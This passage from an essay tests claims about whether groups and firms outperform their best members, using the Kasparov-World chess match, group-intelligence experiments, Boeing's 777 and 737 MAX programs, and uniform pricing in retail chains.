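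Microsoft hosted the match on its MSN website. Kasparov played White and moved every 48 hours. The World Team had 24 hours to vote on a reply and played the most popular move. Microsoft (1999) counted more than 58,000 voters by the end, from over 75 countries, though only about 5,000 people voted on a typical move. Four young players served as coaches: Etienne Bacrot (16), Florin Felecan (19), Irina Krush (15) and Elisabeth Pähtz (14). Each recommended a move. Voters could choose one of these or enter their own, according to Microsoft's *World Chess Champion Garry Kasparov Makes First Move Against World Team* (1999). Marko and Haworth (1999), in *The Kasparov-World Match*, estimate that 90 to 95 percent of voters saw only the coaches' moves. The rest gathered on a bulletin board, where 10 to 20 people did most of the respected analysis.

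Kasparov also had help. He took advice from other strong players and from a chess program, Deep Junior, and he read the bulletin board where his opponents planned their moves.

### How Kasparov won

The first nine moves followed known theory. On the tenth, the World Team played a queen move that nobody had recorded before, attacking two of Kasparov's central pawns at once. Krush had found the idea on an old pocket chess set during a tournament in Philadelphia. Krush and Regan (1999), in *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess*, describe how she showed it to her trainers, introduced it on the bulletin board and e-mailed Pähtz to say she would propose it. The move narrowly won the vote, and Kasparov called it "a great move, an important contribution to chess".

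From then until move 50, the World Team always played what Krush recommended, even when the other three coaches agreed on something else. Some votes were close, such as the one on move 26, which her choice won by 42.61 percent to 42.14. The organizers had scheduled a London press conference for the day they expected the game to end, but that day The Independent's *Games* reported that the two sides were still in a daunting endgame.

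After 50 moves each side had a queen and a few pawns, and with correct play the game would have ended in a draw. On move 51 the voters rejected Krush's recommendation for the first time in forty moves. Some people claimed to have stuffed the ballot. Microsoft replied that this was impossible, but a team member named Martin Sims then disproved this by casting 5 percent of the votes on move 53 himself. On move 52 the voters again preferred another coach's move to Krush's. On move 58 her e-mail reached Microsoft too late, and the voters chose a move that people on the bulletin board already knew would lose. In the next vote the team protested by choosing to give away the queen, but Microsoft annulled the vote because of ballot stuffing. On October 22, after Kasparov's 62nd move, 51 percent voted to resign.

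Marko and Haworth put much of the blame on the voting system and the late e-mail. Marko had edited the team's analysis during the match, so he had some reason to feel let down. But later computer analysis, which covers every possible position with so few pieces, shows that the team could still have drawn after its moves on turns 51 and 52. The losing move was the 54th, a pawn advance that Krush and the bulletin board had recommended. Bacrot had proposed moving the queen to the center, which would have saved the game. Krush's delayed suggestion for move 58 would have made Kasparov work harder, but Regan's *Proving the Draw^H^H^H^H Win After 58...Qf5* reported that it lost too. (The ^H marks represent backspaces that delete the word "Draw".) So the voters made the fatal error by trusting the team's best-organized analysts.

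### What the crowd achieved

The World Team played far better than its average member. In *Kasparov versus the World*, Michael Nielsen reports that illegal moves got 2.4 percent of the votes on one turn, and obviously bad moves got up to 10 percent on others. He argues that the team still became stronger than any individual player, perhaps stronger than anyone in history except Kasparov at his peak.

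That is a lot to conclude from one game. Chess ratings give a rough idea of what the team's best members could have done alone. If a player is rated $D$ points below an opponent, the standard formula for the share of points she can expect is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{D/400}}$$

A strong player who commented on Nielsen's essay put Kasparov 300 to 400 points above Krush and about 150 above Alexander Khalifman, a Russian grandmaster who worked closely with her during the match. A gap of 350 points gives an expected score of 12 percent, and a gap of 150 gives 30 percent. So the team's strongest regular helpers were underdogs, but Khalifman at least could have hoped for a draw fairly often. (He took time out from the match to win one of the two rival world championships.)

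Those ratings also come from games played at the board against the clock. When the same commenter plays correspondence chess at about a move a day, he has trouble beating people rated 1,000 points below him, because they can look up openings and try out moves on a real board. Some of the World Team's strength therefore came from having a whole day to think. A match between Kasparov and Khalifman alone under the same conditions would help show how much came from the crowd, but nobody ran one.

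Crowds have had mixed results in other matches of this kind. Anatoly Karpov easily beat an internet crowd in 1996, and Nielsen attributes the crowd's stronger showing against Kasparov three years later to better coordination. Paul, in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player*, notes that Viswanathan Anand beat about 70,000 people in 2024. Michigan Public's *Team World manages a draw in marathon chess showdown* (2025) reported that Magnus Carlsen drew with a team of 143,000 in 2025, again with a day for each move. On move 5 of that game, 35 percent of the crowd voted for a move that would have lost a piece. According to TarjeiJS, in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*, it missed winning the vote by only 700 votes. By 2025 any voter with a phone could run a chess program much stronger than Carlsen, and nobody can be sure how many did, so I would put more weight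 on the 1999 match.

### Why voting helps, and when it doesn't

The classic argument for trusting a crowd comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published his jury theorem in 1785. Suppose that $n$ people, where $n$ is odd, vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them right. Each person has probability $p$ of voting correctly, and their errors are independent. The probability that the majority is right is then

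$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

If each voter is right 60 percent of the time, a majority of 11 voters is right about 75 percent of the time and a majority of 101 about 98 percent. As the group grows, the correct votes outnumber the scattered errors more reliably. If each voter is right less than 50 percent of the time, adding voters makes the majority less accurate. At 40 percent, a majority of 101 is right only about 2 percent of the time.

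A chess vote breaks most of these conditions, starting with independence. If 101 voters all copy one adviser who is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is also right 60 percent of the time. Most of the World Team chose among four coaches, and as the game went on they increasingly followed Krush. One voter commented under Nielsen's essay that by move 18 he rarely looked at anyone else's suggestions. Ballot stuffers also broke independence by casting multiple votes each.

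Chess also offers about 30 legal moves in a typical position instead of two, but this matters little because random errors spread thinly over many moves. Suppose half of 5,000 voters pick among 30 moves at random, and the other half split 55 to 45 between two sensible ones. Each random move gets about 83 votes, while the sensible ones get well over 1,000 each, so the illegal and silly votes don't affect the result. Shared mistakes, such as the natural-looking blunder that attracted 35 percent of Carlsen's opponents, are far more dangerous. In a difficult endgame, where the right move may look wrong to almost everyone, the voters are probably below Condorcet's threshold.

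The theorem also covers only one decision, while a game requires many. If a game contains 30 moments when a wrong move would lose, a crowd that gets each one right 98 percent of the time survives them all with probability $0.98^{30}$, or about 55 percent.

Another commenter on Nielsen's essay, who had voted in the match, couldn't see how voters who mostly followed one coach or another could play better than the coaches themselves, who were all weaker than Kasparov. One reason is that advisers tend to blunder at different times. If each of four coaches independently makes a serious mistake on 5 percent of critical moves, the chance that two or more do so on the same move is about 1.4 percent. Voters who choose a move that two coaches support can therefore avoid most of the blunders. Marko and Haworth likewise credit the coaches with never agreeing on a weak move that would have lost the game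 early.

The rest of the answer is Krush's analysis tree, a public record of possible moves, replies, and the best arguments for and against each line. She kept updating it with ideas from the bulletin board and from grandmasters who wrote to her. People could work on different branches without repeating one another's work, and everyone could see any refutation that someone found. This let the team find good moves and, just as importantly, persuade the voters that they were good. On move 19, people on the bulletin board found a flaw in the analysis of a group of Russian grandmasters, and the voters chose a different move.

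Some of Nielsen's readers objected that this was a game between Kasparov and a few experts, with thousands of people following along. Kasparov thought so too. Krush disagreed and stressed how much she took from other people. I think the objectors are mostly right about the voters. But Krush, who was 15, could sort through the crowd's ideas, and that made her more useful to the team than stronger players who ignored the crowd. This is still a form of collective intelligence, though it depends on perhaps twenty people more than on 50,000.

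Even with a perfect analysis tree, adding many analysts lets a team look only a little further ahead. If every position offers three replies worth considering, looking $d$ half-moves ahead means checking $3^d$ lines. A thousand equally fast analysts can check a thousand times as many lines as one, but this lets them see only $\log_3 1000 \approx 6.3$ half-moves further, or about three moves for each side, though that could easily decide a game.

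### Can a group beat its best member?

The missing comparison with the best member is easier to make in a laboratory. In *Groups Perform Better Than the Best Individuals on Letters-to-Numbers Problems* (2006), Laughlin, Hatch, Silver and colleagues gave a code-breaking puzzle to 760 students, who worked alone or in groups of two to five. The letters A to J stood for the digits 0 to 9 in a random order, and the students tried to work out the whole code in as few trials as possible. On each trial they proposed a sum in letters, learned the answer in letters, and guessed which digit one letter stood for.

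A larger group is more likely to include a good puzzle-solver, so the experimenters compared each group with the best of the same number of people working alone. Groups of three, four and five did better than that person, while pairs only did as well. Groups of five did no better than groups of three.

Earlier experiments, on other kinds of problems, had mostly found that groups did no better than their best member. Laughlin's explanation is that groups do well when a correct answer is demonstrable, meaning that a member who has found it can prove it to the others with knowledge they all share. The letter code meets this condition almost perfectly, because anyone who can add can check a proposed solution. A short chess combination also meets it, but a subtle endgame doesn't, which may be why Bacrot's saving move on turn 54 lost the vote. Yudkowsky thinks that corporate strategy is more like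 Go than like designing an aircraft, and that corporations are usually strategically dumber than their smartest employee. If so, a plausible reason is that an employee with a better strategy often can't prove it is better until the company has tried it.

### Measuring the intelligence of groups

Researchers have separately studied whether some groups are generally smarter than others. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarize this pattern with a general factor of intelligence. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris, Pentland and colleagues (2010) looked for the same pattern in groups of two to five, with 699 people in total. In the first of two experiments, 40 groups of three did tasks such as brainstorming, solving visual puzzles and planning a shopping trip, then played checkers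 against a computer.

One factor accounted for 43 percent of the variance in the groups' scores, meaning the spread of the scores around their averages. This sounds like more than it is. The average correlation between two tasks was only 0.28. For five tasks that all correlate at that level, the first factor accounts for

$$\frac{1 + 4 \times 0.28}{5} \approx 42\%$$

of the variance, and it would account for 20 percent even if the tasks had nothing in common. Still, a group's score on the factor correlated with its checkers result at 0.52, while its members' average intelligence correlated with it at only 0.18. The second experiment, with 152 groups, gave similar results. Groups scored higher when their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and lower when a few people did most of the talking.

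Credé and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reexamined this experiment and several later ones and argued that the data did not support a general factor. The factor explained little of the variation on many of the tasks, and weak correlations could arise in other ways. For instance, a few groups that made little effort would do badly at everything, which would make unrelated tasks look correlated. Bates and Gupta (2017), in *Smart Groups of Smart People*, ran three studies with 312 people and found that members' individual IQ accounted for about 80 percent of the differences between groups, which contradicts the original finding fairly directly.

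*Quantifying Collective Intelligence in Human Groups* (Riedl, Kim, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) then combined 22 studies, with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. It did find a general factor, and how a group worked together predicted that factor better than its members' skill did. The paper had much more data than either critique, but Woolley co-wrote it and many of the studies came from the same circle of researchers, so I'd want an independent replication before relying on the result. More importantly here, the factor compares small groups with other small groups, so a group could have the highest score ever recorded and still lose to its own best member.

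### Why more people don't make a group faster

AISafety.info's claim that no group could play great chess at one second per move rests on a limit that the computer architect Gene Amdahl described in 1967 when writing about machines with many processors. If a share $s$ of a job is serial and $n$ workers divide the rest equally, then

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{s + (1 - s)/n}$$

This is the earlier formula for project hours, rewritten as a ratio. With $s = 0.1$, as in that example, a thousand workers finish 9.9 times as fast as one, and no number of workers can finish ten times as fast.

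The formula leaves out the time spent on coordination. If each worker adds one ten-thousandth of the time one person would need for the whole job in meetings and messages, the fastest team has about 95 people and works 8.4 times as fast as one person. Adding more people slows the work down, and a team of a thousand is only about 5 times as fast as one person.

Choosing a chess move in one second is almost entirely serial. Each player has to see the position and recognize what matters in it, and adding players doesn't make any of them faster at this. Even a day was sometimes too short for the World Team. On move 15, Krush had one unresolved objection to a promising rook move, and the answer came after her deadline.

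Amdahl's law applies to a job of fixed size, though. In 1988 the computer scientist John Gustafson pointed out that people with more processors usually take on bigger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner. The World Team did much the same, using its extra people to examine more lines in the same 24 hours. Groups can also do slow work in advance. The World Team obtained a complete computer analysis of one rare type of endgame before it knew whether the game would get there. People have also produced great chess at one second per move, but indirectly, by spending decades writing programs that can play it. This does not refute the original claim about groups that have to do the thinking themselves.

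### Would ten thousand physicists have found general relativity?

Nobody can rerun history to directly test AISafety.info's other claim, about ten thousand average physicists and Einstein's theory of gravity, but we can check the assumptions behind it.

The example leaves Einstein out of the group only if "average" describes every one of the ten thousand. If it means ten thousand people drawn at random from a large population of physicists, some of them will be exceptional. When one physicist in $m$ has the necessary ability, the chance that the group includes at least one is

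$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right)^{10{,}000}$$

This probability is about 63 percent if one person in ten thousand has the ability and about 1 percent if one in a million does. We don't know which is closer for Einstein's ability.

Einstein didn't do all the work alone either. In 1907 he had the starting idea, that a person in free fall doesn't feel his own weight. By 1912 he knew he needed a mathematics of curved space, and his friend Marcel Grossmann found it in the existing literature. Michele Besso helped him calculate the orbit of Mercury from an early version of the theory, which gave the wrong answer. In November 1915, as Einstein was completing the theory, the mathematician David Hilbert was close behind him with related equations. Hilbert had heard Einstein lecture that summer, so his work wasn't an independent discovery, but it suggests that other people could finish the theory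 once they had Einstein's early steps.

A group could have divided up the mathematics and the calculations. The conceptual work looks much more serial, because Einstein had to build each wrong version before he could see what was wrong with it. If half of his eight years went on such steps, ten thousand helpers would have saved him at most four years, a small gain for so many people.

The harder problem for a group would have been recognizing the right idea. In Laughlin's terms, general relativity wasn't demonstrable until late 1915, when the finished theory explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not. Before that, Gunnar Nordström had a simpler rival theory that fit the physics of the time better. Max Planck, a leading European physicist, is said to have warned Einstein that he wouldn't succeed and that nobody would believe him if he did. A vote among physicists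 in 1913 might well have ended the project.

Commenters on *Superintelligence 5* disagree about whether recognition limits science in general. One says he counted significant advances in four lists and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He concludes that a scientific community can absorb only so much genius, however many geniuses it contains. Others reply that the easy discoveries come first and that a discovery such as general relativity can be made only once. A physicist who worked on graphene adds that each experiment he did in the field was much harder than the one before. One commenter acknowledges that the decline fits both explanations.

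In the early 1960s Richard Feynman taught a course that derived Einstein's equations another way, by treating gravity as a force carried by particles, as physicists already treated electromagnetism. He knew which equations he was looking for, so this route looks easier than it would have been without that knowledge. But it builds on ideas that many people developed for other reasons, so a world without Einstein would probably have reached general relativity eventually, perhaps decades late. I think AISafety.info's claim is probably right about ten thousand average physicists with a deadline, but it is much weaker for a whole profession that can wait for new tools and for an unusual member to turn up.

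## What Boeing can design and what it failed to notice

Arbital gives aircraft design as an example of a task at which corporations are strongly superhuman. The best passenger aircraft that Boeing can design is probably far better than the best that any one of its engineers could design alone. The Boeing 777, a long-range twin-engine jet that entered service in 1995, shows how large the gap is. It has about three million parts, according to Design News (1996). At the peak, about 4,200 Boeing engineers worked on it at 13 sites, along with about 20,000 more at 545 supplier companies.

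Part of Boeing's advantage is working time. The project began in 1990 and the plane first flew in June 1994. If 4,200 engineers worked on it for all four years, they put in 16,800 years of work, or 420 careers of 40 years each. (The true figure for Boeing's own staff is lower, since 4,200 was the peak, but the estimate leaves out suppliers.) A designer who never aged or forgot anything might do that much work alone, but she would also have to master aerodynamics, hydraulics, wiring, software and seat design as well as the specialists do. Glende (1997), in *The Boeing 777*, notes that airplanes had become so complex, and jobs so specialized, that no one understood every aspect of developing one.

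### How Boeing divided up the 777

According to Glende, the 777's chief engineer for systems, departments on a large airplane project tend to work one after another, each throwing its results "over the fence" to the next. For the 777, Boeing instead set up design/build teams, 238 of them at the peak. Each team was responsible for one area of the airplane, including its parts, manufacturing plans and tools. Engineers sat with people from manufacturing, purchasing, maintenance and finance, and often with airline staff, so someone who knew that a mechanic couldn't reach a valve could object before Boeing released the drawing.

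This works because a team needs to know very little about the rest of the airplane. The people who design a hinge for a wing flap need to know where it attaches, what load it must carry and how much room it has, but they don't have to understand the engines. Engineers call such an agreement about how two parts connect an interface. As long as a team keeps to its interfaces, it can change everything else about its part without consulting anyone. This lets a company split a problem too large for one mind into thousands of smaller ones that a single person can understand.

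The teams also shared a digital model of the whole airplane. According to IEEE Spectrum (1995), Boeing had previously used the design program, CATIA, only for small parts of other aircraft. Designers reserved space for each part with a rough shape, then refined the shape until a factory could work from it. They assembled the parts on screen and looked for collisions, and a separate organization reviewed each section of the airplane. Another Boeing account, also titled *The BOEING 777*, describes a viewer that let engineers move through up to 1,500 models at once. Such a model replaces a lot of conversation, because a wiring designer can see that a duct is in her way without knowing who designed it.

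Parts that each meet their specifications can still fail when combined, so Boeing also tested the combinations. Glende describes a laboratory where Boeing connected the airplane's real electronics, wiring and cockpit equipment, and test pilots ran each test as a flight. Engineers analyzed how single and multiple failures would affect the whole airplane and reviewed the messages pilots would see. They loaded one airframe until the wing broke and put another through a simulated flight about every four minutes, day and night. Five aircraft then flew the test program, and the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to certify the airplane.

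Glende reports that the 777 had 60 to 90 percent fewer design changes and fitting problems than the earlier 767. He projects that the total program will cost 15 to 20 percent less, even though the new tools and methods raised the initial expense. He was assessing his own program, so the percentages deserve some caution. But airlines had flown the 777 for more than 250,000 hours by then, which is good evidence that the division of labor worked.

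### What coordination costs

Among $n$ people, the number of possible pairs is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

which is 45 for ten people and 499,500 for a thousand. For the 4,500 engineers whom Glende counts, it is about 10.1 million. If every pair had to talk for just one minute a week, each engineer would spend 75 hours a week talking.

Dividing the engineers into teams cuts this number sharply. If the engineers form 238 teams of 19, there are 171 pairs within each team, or 40,698 in all, plus 28,203 pairs of teams. That makes about 69,000 links, less than 1 percent of the original number, and most pairs of teams have little to discuss.

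A strict hierarchy needs even fewer links, because everyone except the head reports to one person. With ten people under each manager, 4,500 engineers fit into four levels below the top. But a fact sent this way between engineers in different divisions has to go through seven managers. If each of them passes it on 90 percent of the time, it arrives with probability $0.9^7$, or about 48 percent. Managers can't pass on everything, since the person at the top would then have to read what 4,500 people wrote. They summarize instead, and tend to leave out the doubts about a conclusion when they do.

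Modular design loses a different kind of information, because an interface records what one team promises another but usually not the assumptions behind the promise. If a danger arises from a combination of a sensor, a piece of software and a startled pilot, each team can keep its promises without removing the danger.

### What employees knew about the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in March 2017, was an update of a design from the 1960s. Its larger engines changed how the plane handled in some conditions, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the measured angle between the wing and the oncoming air was dangerously steep, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, a small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The plane had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one on any given flight, so a single faulty sensor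 could make it push the nose down repeatedly when nothing was wrong.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) traces what people inside Boeing knew. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after obtaining about 600,000 pages of records and conducting two dozen interviews.

The first warning came from a simulator in 2012. One test pilot, with help from a colleague, dealt with a runaway stabilizer in about four seconds. Another took more than ten and found the result catastrophic, a term the FAA uses for failures likely to kill several people. An engineer asked by email whether Boeing should rate the failure as catastrophic, since some pilots might not recognize it in time. Boeing chose the milder rating of "hazardous" because it assumed trained pilots would work together. Under that rating, MCAS didn't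 need a backup sensor. The ten-second result appeared in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. At least four Boeing employees authorized to act on the FAA's behalf worked on these documents or received copies. The committee found no sign that any of them told the FAA, and Boeing said it had no duty to share the documents.

In December 2015 an engineer who was also an authorized representative asked whether Boeing was "vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures with the MCAS implementation" or whether something checked the data. Boeing nevertheless kept the single sensor.

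On March 30, 2016, the two heads of the MAX program approved a stronger version of MCAS. It worked at lower speeds and could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, up from 0.6. Boeing didn't redo its analysis of what would happen if MCAS failed. Within hours of the approval, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed didn't know about the redesign, and the committee couldn't establish whether the chief technical pilot did.

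That June, a test pilot found that MCAS kept undoing his adjustments to the stabilizer. The engineer who had asked about the sensor in December wanted Boeing to look into the problem. In the e-mails that followed, someone asked what would happen if the sensor data were faulty, and a colleague wrongly replied that "MCAS shuts down immediately". Someone else asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague thought it wasn't, but added that a pilot might struggle against MCAS until the plane was badly out of balance. At a meeting on June 22, the participants decided that other systems would react to a sensor failure and that MCAS didn't need to be redesigned to handle one.

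The engineers got answers to their questions, but the answers were wrong. In the letter-code experiments, groups did well because any member could prove a solution to the others. The claim that MCAS would shut down was just as easy to check. An engineer could have fed a false reading into a simulator and watched what happened, but nobody had the job of doing so.

The chief project engineer, Michael Teal, had approved the redesign without knowing that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond. He told the committee's staff that he had relied on the program's engineers, none of whom formally reported to him. He said that "none of them worked for me but all of them worked for me".

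On the MAX, Boeing also failed to use what its other programs had worked out. Its KC-46 military tanker had a version of MCAS that drew on at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and switched off when the pilot pulled back on the controls. The 777 program had studied how failures would affect the whole airplane and what messages the pilots would see. American accident investigators quoted by the House committee found that Boeing had not evaluated all the alerts that a false sensor reading could set off along with MCAS on the MAX. Glende had pointed out in 1997 that keeping an experienced team together is a problem because up to 15 years can pass between new airplanes.

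The FAA's knowledge was also fragmented. Information about MCAS was spread over two certification plans, and an international panel of aviation authorities concluded that Boeing had delivered it to "disconnected groups". By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing. The panel thought the FAA would probably have demanded a special review if its technical staff had known the details.

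The last failure to pass on information happened at an airline. On October 28, 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot riding in the cockpit recognized the problem and told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabilizer. They landed safely, but the captain's log entry left out what they had done. The next day, another crew flew the same plane. MCAS activated more than 20 times, and the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after another false reading, killing all 157 aboard.

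Psychologists call a problem like this a hidden profile, because a group can see the right answer only by combining facts that different members hold. In 1985 Garold Stasser and William Titus gave groups of students facts about candidates for student president. When each member saw only some of the best candidate's strengths, most groups chose someone else. Groups tend to spend their discussions on what everyone already knows. Boeing's engineers were much better qualified to judge their problem than the students were to judge theirs, but the engineers were spread across many more meetings.

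### The price of extra training

Boeing wanted pilots of the older 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without training in a simulator. Under its 2011 contract with Southwest Airlines, Boeing would owe a discount of at least a million dollars on each plane if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the discounts would total at least 391 million dollars if it bought all the planes.

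This goal shaped the design. In 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". The same year an engineer proposed adding a computed airspeed indicator, like the one on Boeing's 787. Managers rejected it because of the cost and because it might have led to simulator training. Boeing was also racing to compete with a new Airbus model, and the program's leaders kept a countdown clock in their conference room. In a 2016 survey, 39 percent of the authorized representatives who replied said they had perceived undue pressure.

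The evidence that these goals influenced decisions is stronger for some decisions than for others. The motive is explicit in the records from 2013. At the June 2016 meeting, participants gave technical reasons, and we can't tell whether they would have reached a different conclusion without a deadline. But raising some questions did threaten the training goal. An engineer who persuaded colleagues that MCAS was dangerous would also have strengthened the case for putting every MAX pilot in a simulator.

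### The legal cases

Boeing no longer faces criminal charges over the crashes. In November 2025 a judge dismissed a charge of conspiracy to defraud the United States under an agreement that costs the company 1.1 billion dollars, according to Khaleej Times' *US jury finds Boeing not guilty in 737 MAX grounding lawsuit* (2026). In May 2026 a Seattle jury rejected the Polish airline LOT's claim for income it lost while regulators grounded the 737 MAX. In 2022 a Texas jury acquitted Boeing's former chief technical pilot of fraud.

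Boeing has settled nearly all of the families' claims. It accepted responsibility for the Ethiopian crash, so the trial described in KNBA's *Jury orders Boeing to pay $49.5 million* (2026) was only about how much it owed one family. The court had dismissed that family's claims for punitive damages against Boeing executives and suppliers, and their lawyers intend to appeal.

In the latest verdict, in August 2026, a Chicago jury awarded 29 million dollars to the family of a United Nations employee, according to CP24's *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim's family* (2026). That left two cases from the Ethiopian crash and none from the Lion Air crash, according to Știrile ProTV's *Boeing, obligată să plătească 29 de milioane de dolari familiei unei victime*, a Romanian news report. Yudkowsky counts managers' fear of personal punishment among the main restraints on corporations.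 In this case, the legal penalties have fallen much more on the company's finances than on the people who ran the program.

### Is a firm dumber than its smartest employee?

The 777 is strong evidence for Yudkowsky's claim about parallel design work. The MAX supports his view that firms are usually strategically dumber than their smartest employee, but it doesn't quite fit his distinction between design and strategy. Whether MCAS should depend on one sensor was a design question, and he rates firms highest on design. Boeing seems to do well when a task divides cleanly and someone is responsible for checking how the pieces fit together, but it did badly when a danger involved several teams and nobody was responsible for the whole of it.

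Boeing's strategic decision to make avoiding simulator training a design objective looks poor even from the shareholders' point of view. Boeing stood to lose at most about 400 million dollars on the Southwest contract. The criminal settlement alone cost nearly three times that, and the MAX was also grounded for 20 months. Adding a second sensor would have been a better plan, and at least one employee had asked the question that leads to it. Boeing was therefore not instrumentally efficient relative to its own staff.

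It is less fair to compare a firm with whichever employee turned out to be right. Suppose each of 4,500 engineers has one chance in a thousand of questioning any particular flaw. The calculation used for the ten thousand physicists then gives about a 99 percent chance that at least one of them questions it. So after almost any disaster, investigators will find someone who saw it coming. That person may have been wrong about a dozen other things, and the House committee had no reason to count the warnings that proved groundless. A fair test would require choosing the employee in advance. On the MAX program, the natural choice would have been the chief project engineer, who knew less about MCAS than several people below him.

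A defender of firms can also reply that individuals fail to use what they know. They forget things, go years without connecting two facts they know, and avoid conclusions that would cost them money, even when no manager tells them to. A person does have the advantage of being able to connect facts by chance, whereas departments need a meeting or a memo to share theirs. Internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on outcomes, might also bring together what departments know, but few firms have tried them. A firm can, however, write things down and pay someone to look for connections, as Boeing did on the 777.

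A firm can waste more of its knowledge than a person does and still get more right. Suppose a firm's staff know of 1,000 serious hazards in a design and the firm acts on 950 of them, while one very careful engineer knows of 100 and acts on 99. The firm ignores 50 hazards that somebody knew about and the engineer ignores only one, but the firm has dealt with almost ten times as many. A firm can be dumber than some employee on 50 questions and still design a far safer airplane than that employee could.

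To measure this properly, researchers could plant known flaws in a design and give it to a firm and to one engineer, chosen beforehand, who has the same records, the same deadline and the power to order tests. They would count the flaws each side fixes and the false alarms each raises, since investigating too many false alarms can keep an airplane from being finished. They would also record which flaws somebody at the firm had noticed. If employees had noticed most of the flaws the firm fails to fix, its weakness is communication, and better organization could help. Reorganizing would do much less about flaws that no one had noticed, because the limit there is what the firm's people can see.

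## Whether firms pursue one goal and improve themselves, tested in shops and mills

Boeing's managers never put together what their own staff knew, so they could have made the same mistakes even if profit had been their only goal. We would learn more about firms' goals from a firm that passed up profit it could have found in its own records. Retail chains are a good place to look because they set thousands of prices and record every sale.

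### One price for rich towns and poor towns

In *Uniform Pricing in U.S. Retail Chains* (2019), the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow used checkout records from 2006 to 2014 to compare what pairs of stores charged for identical products. The records covered more than 20,000 stores in 73 American food, drugstore and mass-merchandise chains. Two stores in the same chain charged nearly the same, even if one was in a much richer area or had many more competitors nearby. Within a chain, prices were less than 1 percent higher for each extra $10,000 of local income per person.

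Uniform prices cost a chain money if its customers differ in how they react to prices. Economists measure the reaction by the elasticity $\eta$, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 percent. If $\eta$ is constant and each unit costs the store $c$, the most profitable price is

$$p^{*} = \frac{\eta}{\eta - 1}\, c$$

In a hypothetical example, two stores each pay $1 for an item and would each sell 1,000 units at $1.67. If $\eta$ is 2 in the first store, its best price is $2.00. If $\eta$ is 3 in the second, its best price is $1.50. The best single price for both is $1.67, which earns $1,333 in total. Separate prices earn $1,380, only 3.5 percent more, although the first store's best price is a third higher than the second's. The gain is small because profit hardly changes when a price is near its best level.

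DellaVigna and Gentzkow estimated each store's elasticity from how its sales responded when prices changed. Within a chain, prices varied with elasticity only about a tenth as much as the formula requires, and the median chain gave up an estimated $16 million of profit a year. Across chains, those whose customers cared less about price charged more, by roughly the right amount. So a typical chain seems to get its overall price level about right but barely adjust prices from store to store.

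People in the industry often gave DellaVigna and Gentzkow two reasons for uniform pricing, managerial inertia and brand image. Pricing store by store takes analysts, software and someone with the authority to overrule old habits, and managers rarely get blamed for leaving prices alone. Customers who find the same cereal cheaper across town may also feel cheated and shop elsewhere. RetailWire's *Should uniform pricing be the norm for large chains?* reports research that offers a third reason, that a large chain in competitive markets may earn more with one national price because local pricing would invite local price wars. The $16 million estimate leaves out rivals' responses, so it would miss this benefit.

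Chains that charge uniform prices out of inertia aren't maximizing profit, but chains that do so to protect their brand image or avoid price wars may be, in which case part of the $16 million loss isn't real. Anyone can make a firm's behavior look optimal by assuming a hidden cost, so testing these explanations requires finding where their predictions differ. Inertia predicts that chains will start to vary their prices once software makes it easy or a consultant shows them the gain. Brand image predicts that they will hold back even then, and that they will vary prices most on products customers can't easily compare.

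In either case, the chains usually charged shoppers in poorer areas more than the profit-maximizing price, because those shoppers tend to be more sensitive to price. Uniform pricing also spreads the effects of local shocks to distant places. When house prices collapsed in some American counties during the Great Recession, retail prices changed in faraway counties that the same chains served.

### Three directors whose votes contradict each other

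A firm can also lack a consistent goal even when nobody in it is lazy or confused. Suppose a board of three directors must decide whether to open a store in a new town. They agree that the firm should open the store if and only if local demand is strong and it can find a good manager.

| | Is demand strong? | Can the firm find a manager? | Should the firm open the store? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
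| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, yet the majority accepts both conditions for opening the store and still votes against opening it. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. It grew out of a similar puzzle about courts, where a panel of judges can find by majority that every element of a claim is met and still vote to reject it.

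Three directors would contradict themselves this way in 6 of 64 cases, or about 9 percent of the time, if each were equally likely to say yes or no to each condition, independently of the others. The contradiction can be much more common in large groups. If 60 percent of a company's shareholders accept each condition and their opinions on the two are unrelated, only 36 percent accept both. A large group of shareholders would then contradict itself almost every time it voted.

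A better voting rule alone won't fix this. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure can meet four reasonable-looking demands at once when the questions are connected as they are here. The procedure must accept any consistent set of opinions from the members, treat all members alike, settle each question by the same rule based only on what members think about that question, and produce complete and consistent answers.

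List and Pettit's solution, in their book *Group Agency* (2011), is to give up the third demand. A board can vote only on the conditions and let the decision follow. In the example it would open the store, although two of the three directors think it shouldn't. Alternatively, it can take a provisional vote on every question, check for conflicts with what it has already decided, and discuss which answer to change. Both procedures keep the board's views consistent over time. But nobody can work out the board's view on a question just by counting the directors' views on it.

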